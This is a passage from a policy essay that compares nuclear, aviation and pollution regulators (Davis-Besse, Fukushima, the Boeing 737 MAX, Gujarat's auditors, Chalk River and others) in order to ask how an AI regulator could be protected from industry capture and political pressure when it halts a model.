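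Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, replied on behalf of all the commissioners that the Inspector General had been unfair. He argued that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted, that nobody had known about the acid damage, and that the NRC had always allowed owners to argue for a later date. Meserve is right that the hole the acid made in the lid cannot count against a decision about cracks, because nobody expected it.

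His claim that safety came first is harder to check. The staff kept no record of who attended the meeting or how they voted, and did not write down their reasons until a year later. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's own estimate was higher than the agency normally accepts. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was not balanced and rejected GAO's advice to write guidance on when to shut a plant.

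Neither inquiry blamed the White House or Congress for the delay. The pressure came from the company's finances, the agency's own goals and the prospect of a lawsuit. Protecting regulators from dismissal by the president does little about any of these, and it doesn't help inspectors recognise a danger. Inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid well before 2001 without realising what they could mean.

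### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan had joined the Convention, but before 2011 its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement Article 8 seems to rule out. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was founded in 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In 2007 an IAEA review team judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, though it suggested making this clearer in law.

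In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. The nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres. The three reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO gave NISA the 15-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

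This is the strongest case for separating a safety regulator from a ministry that wants the industry to grow, but two facts complicate it. First, NISA sometimes halted reactors. In 2002 it suspended one at Fukushima Daiichi for a year because TEPCO had tampered with a leak test. Second, the parliamentary commission also criticised the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry. That body had told operators they did not need to plan for a long power failure, and then asked them to write the justification.

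The parliamentary commission put much of the blame on the companies' influence and on regulators who knew less than the people they regulated. Moving NISA elsewhere would have removed one reason for it to be lenient with TEPCO, but perhaps not the main one.

### Regulators that made the owner prove safety

France made its nuclear regulator, the ASN, an independent authority in 2006. Its five commissioners served single six-year terms, and the government could not dismiss them over policy. The ASN needed that protection because the state owned about 85 per cent of EDF, which ran every French power reactor. Whenever the ASN shut down a reactor, the government lost money as a shareholder.

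In 2015 the ASN announced that steel in a new reactor at Flamanville contained too much carbon, which can make the steel more likely to crack. It told EDF to look for the same flaw elsewhere, and EDF found that parts in 18 working reactors might have it. Most of the reactors with the worst parts were soon offline for tests. On 18 October 2016 the ASN ordered EDF to test the remaining five within three months, without waiting for their planned maintenance.

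That meant closing reactors as winter approached, when France uses the most electricity. The order stood, and the ASN let most of the reactors restart over the winter with operating limits. Nobody had shown that any of these parts was about to break, but EDF had to show that they were strong enough, which is the reverse of what the NRC's staff required at Davis-Besse.

In 2012, Japan replaced its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission outside the industry ministry. In November 2024 the Authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, its first refusal under the rules that followed the Fukushima accident. Those rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active earthquake fault. The reactor's owner could not rule out that a nearby fault was active and ran under the reactor. The owner had also altered geological records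 it gave to the regulator.

The government wanted more reactors running, so the refusal is some evidence that the new regulator is independent in practice. But the decision was easier than it sounds, because Tsuruga 2 had not run since 2011, so no customer lost electricity, and the regulator took nine years from the owner's application to decide. By then it had approved 17 other reactors, so it is hard to call it hostile to nuclear power.

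Requiring owners to prove that their reactors are safe will keep some safe reactors closed, because it is often impossible to show that a geological fault will never move.

### Elected leaders after Fukushima

On 6 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima disaster, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to close it. Government seismologists had estimated an 87 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the area within 30 years. Kan could only ask, because he had no legal power to order a shutdown. The company agreed three days later and had stopped both running reactors by 14 May.

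Kan may well have been right. The earthquake danger at Hamaoka was well known before Fukushima, and NISA had let the plant run. But without an order, there was no formal finding to check and nothing for a court to review. The head of Japan's main business federation complained that he could not follow Kan's reasoning.

Germany moved faster and with less evidence about the plants it closed. In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami, federal and state leaders announced that the seven oldest would close for three months. Two of them were in Baden-Württemberg, where a state election was due on 27 March, and Merkel's party still lost power there after 58 years.

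In the state of Hesse, the environment ministry issued the order for RWE's Biblis plant on 18 March. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because the ministry had not first heard from RWE and had not established the kind of danger that the law required. The Federal Administrative Court let this ruling stand in December 2013. But parliament had already closed Biblis for good in the summer of 2011, so RWE could only ask for damages.

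Some evidence suggests that Germany was wrong to shut down its reactors. In May 2011 the government's own reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the phase-out cost the country billions a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the nuclear power. But the Bundestag approved the permanent phase-out by 513 votes to 79, and an elected parliament may decide that a country should not bear a risk at all, which no safety regulator has the standing to do.

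### What separates the cases

| Case | Who decided | Main evidence | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US reactors, 1979 | NRC | Invalid earthquake calculations | 5 days after the cause became clear |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | NRC | Operators asleep on duty | 7 days after a tip |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | NRC | Cracks in all six similar reactors | Dropped the order after 8 days; the plant ran 47 days past the deadline |
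| Fukushima Daiichi, 2006–2011 | NISA, inside a ministry | A tsunami could cut off all power | No order in about five years |
| Germany, 2011 | Federal and state governments | An accident in another country | 4 days after the tsunami |
| Hamaoka, 2011 | Prime minister, by request | 87 per cent chance of a great earthquake | 8 weeks after the tsunami |
| France, 2016 | ASN | Flawed steel in similar parts | About 18 months after the first announcement |
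| Tsuruga 2, 2024 | Nuclear Regulation Authority | The owner could not rule out an active fault | 9 years after the application |

These cases cannot show how often each kind of body makes the right decision, because they are famous ones and nobody keeps a list of the times a regulator quietly decided not to act.

The proof that the regulator required fits the outcomes of these cases better than its formal independence does, since the same independent NRC halted reactors in 1979 and 1987 and backed down in 2001. In the 1979 case, in France and at Tsuruga, the regulator acted because the owner could no longer show that the reactor was safe. At Davis-Besse, the staff wanted proof that the reactor was dangerous. A legislature can set the burden of proof by statute, and for AI this may matter more than the rules on dismissing regulators. The law could require a developer to show that a model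 is safe enough once tests raise a specific concern, and let the regulator rely on evidence from similar models.

Elected leaders acted quickly in 2011, but only after a disaster had frightened the public. Hamaoka had been in the same danger in February as it was in May. This delay fits the earlier evidence that voters give little credit for prevention. The independent regulators acted before anyone was hurt, in 1979 and 2016, even though electricity was badly needed both times. This is the best evidence from nuclear power for independence, although it comes from only two cases.

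Regulators of every kind did better when a plant had broken a rule than when the rules were too weak. NISA punished a falsified test but let TEPCO run a plant that a foreseeable tsunami could flood. The NRC closed reactors over faulty calculations because it had a standard for surviving earthquakes, and those calculations no longer showed that the reactors met it. AI has few such standards. Until a legislature or a regulator writes some, an official who wants to halt a model, much like the ministry in Hesse, will have a real worry but no agreed test to judge it by.

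## Capture by industry, and private testers as a remedy

A law that stops a president from firing a regulator does not prevent a company from misleading the regulator's staff or offering them jobs. At Davis-Besse the pressure came from the reactor's owner, and the commissioners' fixed terms did not protect against it. Job protection may even make capture harder to correct, because an elected leader who finds that a commission has grown too friendly with its industry may have to wait years for the commissioners' terms to end.

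### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a lot to a few companies, while each customer loses too little to bother finding out about it. So the companies offer politicians votes and money in return for rules. Stigler tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and to set lower limits where trucks competed more closely with railways.

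Stigler thought that industries especially want rules that keep out competitors. If he was right, a captured AI regulator might wrongly halt a newcomer's model on weak evidence, as well as overlook dangers in the leading companies' models. Making the regulator independent might help a little, because in his account companies get their rules through politicians. But if politicians could no longer instruct the regulator, companies would have more reason to try to influence it directly.

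Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars have been too quick to infer capture from decisions that suited an industry. Such a decision might also be good policy or an honest mistake. Under Carpenter's standard in the book, a researcher must first say what the public interest required and defend that view. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from the public interest towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and did something that could have caused it.

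They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulator, from weak capture, where the regulator still does more good than harm. Much of what critics call capture is probably weak, and the sensible response to weak capture is to repair the agency.

### How companies influence regulators

Regulators usually learn about a product from the company that makes it. TEPCO, for example, withheld its tsunami estimate from Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, until four days before the Fukushima disaster. A company can also mislead a regulator without lying by choosing which tests to run, since an agency without a laboratory won't know what other tests would have shown.

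Officials may also favour companies that could later hire them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That timing doesn't show that Gottlieb favoured Pfizer in office, and it would not meet Carpenter's standard. But a fixed term doesn't remove the temptation, because a commissioner who may serve only once knows from the first day that she will need another job. Banning officials from moving to companies they regulated may deter good people from joining the agency.

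Money can create a similar dependence. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees paid for 65 per cent of the FDA's work in 2022. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years, and reports to the companies on how it used the money and whether it met its deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later ran into more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data.

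Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". Regulators may adopt the views of people they admire, went to university with or see every week. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because there need not be a payment or job offer for researchers to trace.

A regulator can also let a company do part of the regulating. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing.

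### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can weaken a regulator's judgement without any help from politicians. It is not evidence of how an independent regulator would have behaved, because the FAA, which certified the plane in 2017, is part of the Department of Transportation, and the president can remove its head before the five-year term ends.

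Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In earlier decades the FAA appointed such engineers and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing appointed them and they reported to Boeing managers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by late 2016. Roughly 40 FAA staff oversaw the approximately 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

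It makes sense to delegate because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, but those engineers also work for Boeing. A House committee's 2020 report describes a survey in which 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived undue pressure. During a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none of them told the FAA.

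Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about the aircraft did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

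An official could still reasonably have thought that a few months' wait was tolerable. The estimate covered some 4,800 aircraft over several decades, and fewer than 400 were in service. If the danger was spread evenly, the estimate implies only about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in the three months or so before the second one.

The estimate's weak point was its assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within about ten seconds. If ten crews in 100 had failed instead of one, the same arithmetic would have given about 150 crashes and a chance of 10 per cent. Boeing's pilot had taken longer than ten seconds in the simulator, but the FAA did not have that result.

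After the second crash, countries grounded the aircraft in this order:

| Date | Grounded the 737 MAX | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China, then Indonesia | The aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, the European Union, India and others | There is "no basis" for grounding it |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Grounded, because of new evidence |

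China's aviation regulator belongs to its transport ministry and Britain's is a separate public body, but both grounded the plane before the FAA did, so formal independence does not explain who acted first. The regulators' distance from Boeing fits the order better, although foreign governments also had less to lose from grounding an American aircraft. China, for example, was in a trade war with the United States and was developing its own airliner.

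The regulators also wanted different amounts of proof. China acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months of each other. Canada and the United States waited for satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA wanted evidence of danger before it acted, as the NRC's staff had at Davis-Besse.

Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on 12 March to assure him that the aircraft was safe. Trump announced the grounding himself the next day, although the FAA's acting head said the agency had made the decision. An elected leader therefore halted a company's most important product just after the company had lobbied him, though most of the world had already grounded it.

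The MAX case only partly meets Carpenter's standard for capture. The strongest evidence is the growth of delegation, which Boeing had lobbied Congress to extend. The approval of MCAS is weaker evidence, because officials deceived by a company are not knowingly serving it. The decision to keep the plane flying after the first crash may have been an honest misjudgement based on bad information. Limits on delegation and heavy penalties for concealment would have helped more in this case than a rule against dismissing the FAA's head.

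The FAA has since acted faster. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The FAA was still part of the same department and had no new protection from the president. But the missing panel was easier to act on than a hidden software flaw would have been.

### Who has the expertise to test AI

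An AI regulator would start out even more dependent on companies than the FAA was. Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the laboratories that build them.

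The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Its tests may well be rigorous, as Hatheway accepts, but a developer can leave its agreement, so if CAISI recommended a halt, it might lose access to that developer's next model.

Private testers can also depend on the industry they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. METR publishes its findings, and the credits do not show that it softens them. It would still be safer if testers could keep working without a company's goodwill. AI Now Institute points out that testers may also need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which is a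 further conflict because these companies sell AI products that the tests should cover.

Limits on government pay make it hard for the government to catch up with industry. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a top AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. A regulator that cannot hire such people will have to borrow them from companies or trust the companies' own results.

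### An industry-funded standards body

The heads of the leading laboratories disagree about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an "FAA for AI", a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body instead in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The body would help oversee Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs.

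His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI version would have independent technical experts on its board and get most of its money from industry. Companies would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

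Under Hassabis's proposal, the laboratories would help design the first tests, and the body would later develop its own secret tests. That order is practical because the laboratories have the expertise, but it would give the companies the most influence while the body was establishing its practices. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which reduces the risk that the rules would keep out newcomers.

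The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan, and the Trump administration was considering a similar one, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Stigler would have taken this praise as a warning. Posen's work on central banks suggests, more hopefully, that a regulator lasts longer when a powerful industry wants it to exist. Both could be right, since industry support could keep the body secure for as long as it didn't halt anything important.

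### Private testers as protection from politicians

Most supporters of private testing say that it is faster than government and can pay staff better. Wilf-Townsend adds that it would be less exposed to political interference. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect most commissioners from dismissal by the president, but the president cannot dismiss the head of a private auditing firm. The government would still license the auditors. If licences ran for several years and officials could revoke them only through a formal process, politicians would have fewer chances to interfere than they have with an agency they direct every day.

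Private tests would also give the public something to compare with the government's claims. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, outsiders had to choose between trusting evidence the government had not disclosed and trusting the company's defence. Wilf-Townsend expects independent auditors to help guard against government favouritism toward a company as well as hostility, since a president might one day want to protect a national champion from its regulator.

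Wilf-Townsend would leave national security reviews to the executive and warns that the Supreme Court may limit how much power Congress can give to private bodies.

Thomas makes a more detailed proposal for a FINRA-style body for AI. Most of its board members would be independent, and members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and be removable only by the board. A candidate would need majorities of both the industry and the independent members. The body would be funded by a charge on providers of computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law, so that no one company could use its money as leverage. Thomas also expects companies to want enforcement against their rivals, which would give the body some reason to be strict.

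However, the supervising government agency would approve the body's rules and budget and hear appeals, and it could veto new board members. Thomas also expects this agency to handle the most serious violations, including those that call for suspending a released model. An official whom the president can dismiss would then decide the most unpopular halts. Private testers can keep politicians from influencing the finding that a model is dangerous, but in this design they do much less to protect the order to stop it.

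### The Gujarat experiment

Protecting auditors from politicians does little good if they depend on the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the customer.

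Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

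Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones improved.

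Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the pool paid them, but kept misreporting for plants that hired them directly. The problem was therefore the contract more than the auditors' character, and requiring auditors to be reputable would not have solved it.

Wilf-Townsend sees the experiment as a warning that auditors whom companies choose and pay may be worse than useless, because they can certify a dangerous product as safe. The agencies that rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis had a similar conflict of interest, since the banks that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. He also finds hope in the result, because it suggests that a better contract can fix much of the problem, even with the same auditors.

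Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be difficult. Assigning auditors at random requires many auditors who can all do the same work, and few organisations can test a frontier model. A second engineer can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model because one found a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. Gujarat's pollution board could also close plants, which gave their owners a reason to care about an honest report.

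Somebody also has to run the pool. In the experiment, the researchers and the pollution board could run it, and neither had a reason to protect particular plants. If a department under the president assigned and paid the auditors of AI companies, politicians would regain much of the influence that private testing was supposed to limit. If the companies ran the pool jointly, no single company could punish an auditor, but an auditor might still hesitate to report something that would hurt all of them. Thomas's charge on computing power, with a separate board to spend the money, is meant to avoid both problems. Hatheway would rather use public and philanthropic money to support testers at universities and nonprofits.

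The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how much their work was checked all at once, so it cannot show how well a new law would work if it adopted only some of these changes.

### The Illinois and Connecticut laws

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require annual third-party audits of AI developers (Dougherty, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The requirement applies only to companies that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

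Each developer will choose its own auditor and may pay it. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent outright bribery, but a developer that disliked an audit could still hire a different auditor the next year. The old Gujarat system had the same flaw. It is unclear whether free computing credits would count as a financial interest.

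The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may restrict copying and note-taking for security reasons. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has met its duties to write, follow and publish a safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass.

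An auditor who finds a violation can report it but cannot stop the model. Only the state attorney general, an elected official, can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, the $3 million maximum is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

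The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private verifiers. Companies can volunteer to have their models checked, and a company that passes may use the result as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or damage to property. It may not use the result against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the right to use it at all if it misled the verifier or behaved recklessly.

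Fathom, a campaign group that takes no money from AI companies, describes this as a system in which the state sets safety goals and experts check whether products meet them. The Act gives the verifiers more freedom than that, because each would-be verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. A developer could choose the most lenient of the five. The Act does not specify who pays the verifiers, although the obvious candidates are the companies seeking their approval.

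| System | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Whom the tester may want to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experimental | A random draw | A central pool | Whoever runs the pool and repeats the measurements |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Connecticut | The developer, from up to five approved verifiers | The law does not say | The developer and the state commissioner |
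| Hassabis's proposal | One national body does the testing | Mostly industry | The leading laboratories and the federal overseer |
| Thomas's proposal | One national body does the testing | A charge on computing providers | The board and the supervising agency |

Connecticut has a safeguard against lenient verifiers. The commissioner may revoke a verifier's approval if its methods prove ineffective or misleading, or if those methods were at fault when a model it verified caused the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. The threat of losing approval might keep a verifier honest even when its customers would prefer leniency.

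But the commissioner, whom the governor appoints, may also revoke a verifier's approval simply by deciding that its continued participation "would not be in the public interest". A verifier that embarrassed the governor could lose its approval on that ground, so it has little of the political insulation that Wilf-Townsend hopes private testers will provide. Removing the clause would make verifiers more independent of the governor, but it would also make it harder to drop one that had become too close to the companies if nobody could prove it.

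## Dismissing, instructing and overruling a regulator

Elected leaders who dislike a halt can pressure a public regulator as well as a private verifier. They can dismiss the regulator's head, give it instructions, pass a special law, cut its budget or delay the rules it needs. These methods differ in how visible they are to the public and in whether they affect one halt or every later one.

### Five ways to override a halt

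Dismissing a regulator leaves a halt in place until someone signs an order ending it. But the replacement knows why their predecessor was dismissed, as Turkey's central bank governors did, so the dismissal can influence later halts as well as the current one.

Canada's nuclear safety law lets the cabinet give the regulator binding directives, but they must be general, concern "broad policy matters" and be published. A private instruction, such as a minister's phone call to the regulator, leaves no public record. In February 2025 President Trump gave American agencies a much broader instruction than Canada's law allows. His executive order put independent agencies under White House review and forbade their staff to adopt any reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. If Congress told an AI regulator to stop models that give "substantial" help with weapons,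 the president could decide what "substantial" meant until a court disagreed.

A special law is the most open way to overrule a regulator, because legislators must vote on it in public, and it can end a halt within a day or two. Budget cuts are slower and harder to notice. A regulator that cannot pay for tests will find fewer dangers and order fewer halts, and nobody will know which halts are missing. A 2025 executive order lets the White House budget director adjust what independent agencies spend on particular activities to suit the president's priorities.

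The same order requires independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review before publishing them. This review would not normally cover a halt, because a halt is an order against one company rather than a rule. But nuclear regulators found it easier to halt a reactor that had broken a clear standard, so the White House could prevent some halts by delaying the standards they depend on. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates, but not its supervision of banks.

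### The Chalk River reactor

Canada's government used three of these methods in about five weeks over a nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The reactor made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials that doctors use to diagnose and treat diseases such as cancer. A state-owned company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), ran it under a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The Federal Court of Canada's *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) gives a day-by-day account of the dispute.

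The reactor needed a constant flow of cooling water, even in a power cut, so the licence required two pumps to have an emergency power supply. In November 2007, during a routine shutdown, AECL confirmed that neither pump was connected to that supply. CTV News reported that the commission's president, Linda Keen, had ordered the reactor shut. According to the court, she did not need to, because AECL had already shut it down for maintenance and could not restart it without breaking the licence.

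On 27 November AECL proposed a restart with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would require a licence change, and therefore a hearing with evidence that one pump was safe enough. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December. The next day, a Saturday, the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked Keen to hold a hearing immediately and approve the restart. She replied that she would hold a quick hearing as soon as AECL applied. AECL said it could send its documents by 13 December.

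On 10 December the cabinet prepared a directive requiring the commission to consider the health of Canadians who depended on isotopes. It reached Keen at 11 the next morning. That afternoon the government introduced a bill to let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the missing connections. The bill became law on 12 December, the day before AECL's documents were due.

Both sides were trying to protect people's health. According to CTV News, the government argued that the risk from the reactor was small compared with the problems the shortage caused. The reactor had also run for decades without the connections. Keen later told a parliamentary committee that without them the chance of fuel damage was about one in a thousand per year, a thousand times the international standard. AECL disputed this. Even on Keen's figure, the chance during the 120 days was only about 1 in 3,000, and damaged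 fuel would not necessarily have hurt anyone outside the plant. The shortage was already putting patients at risk, so a temporary restart may well have been right.

Keen's best argument was about procedure. She had asked AECL to show that one pump was enough, much as the French regulator asked EDF to show that its steel was strong enough. She had not refused a restart, and AECL had not yet tried to show this. If an operator learns that Parliament will waive a licence condition in an emergency, it has less reason to meet the next one on time. AECL restarted the reactor on 16 December and no accident followed, but an accident was so unlikely that this proves little.

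Keen's removal is harder to defend than the restart. On 27 December Lunn wrote to her that the commission's failure to change its approach after the directive had led Parliament to act. But she had received the directive only hours before the government introduced the bill. Moll recounts in *Putting Commerce Before Safety in the Nuclear Industry* that Prime Minister Stephen Harper accused her of being a partisan of the Liberals, his main opponents. Keen sent a detailed reply on 8 January and asked for an independent review. On 15 January the cabinet removed her as president. The reactor had been running for a month by then, so removing her could not produce any more isotopes and could only influence later decisions.

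Keen sued and lost. Under the nuclear safety law, the commission's members served "during good behaviour", and the cabinet could remove them only for cause. But the law did not protect the president's post in the same way, and the document appointing Keen president used the words "during Our Pleasure". In April 2009 Justice Roger Hughes ruled that the cabinet could end her presidency whenever it liked, as long as it gave her notice and a chance to reply, which it had. She had kept her seat as an ordinary member, at about the same pay, until she resigned in September 2008.

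Hughes added that if the stronger protection had covered the presidency, the government's conduct would have shown "a clear lack of fairness". Keen's lawyers also cited the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but Hughes found nothing in it about the job security of a regulator's president. A legislature that wants to protect the head of an AI regulator should therefore protect the post of chair as well as the seat on the commission. In the United States, the president chooses the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from among its members.

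### American dismissals since 2025

On 13 June 2025, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in a two-line email that took effect immediately. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to NOTUS, although one chair resigned in 2012 after political pressure. Hanson had joined the commission during Trump's first term, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that his current term ran until 2029.

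President Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the dismissal email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Three senators objected that the law let the president remove a commissioner only for cause.

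The White House wanted the NRC to approve reactors faster. Less than a month before the White House fired an NRC commissioner, Trump had signed four executive orders on nuclear power, including one to restructure the NRC, Utility Dive reported. Behr (2025), in *White House fires NRC commissioner*, described speculation that the White House wanted a bigger part in judging the safety of new reactors, which Trump considers a key source of power for AI.

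The order on the NRC requires it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on defined thresholds instead. The letter's signatories supported a more efficient NRC but doubted that the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of the changes on safety.

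The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is still independent. Acharya (2026), in *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, reports his view that fast-growing demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster. The president's supporters could add that voters chose a leader who promised more energy, and that a slow regulator also does harm. By January 2026, the commission again had all five members, three of them Republicans, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

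None of these changes is a case of the NRC failing to shut a dangerous reactor, and a regulator can license new reactors quickly and still close dangerous ones. But commissioners deciding today whether to shut five reactors, as the NRC did in 1979, would know that the president could fire them by email.

In May 2025, Trump dismissed Richard Trumka Jr., Mary Boyle and Alexander Hoehn-Saric, three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order companies to recall dangerous products. They sued, and a federal judge reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect in July while the case continued. By that autumn only one commissioner remained, so commissioners could no longer correct each other's mistakes the way decision-makers can in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

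### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the FTC because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

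Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that officials who carry out the laws are using the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them at will. He also argued that this makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame and "whom to fire". And he doubted that independent agencies had ever been free of politics, since an agency protected from the president tends to become more obedient to Congress. Five senators exerted this kind of congressional influence when they intervened for Lincoln Savings in 1987.

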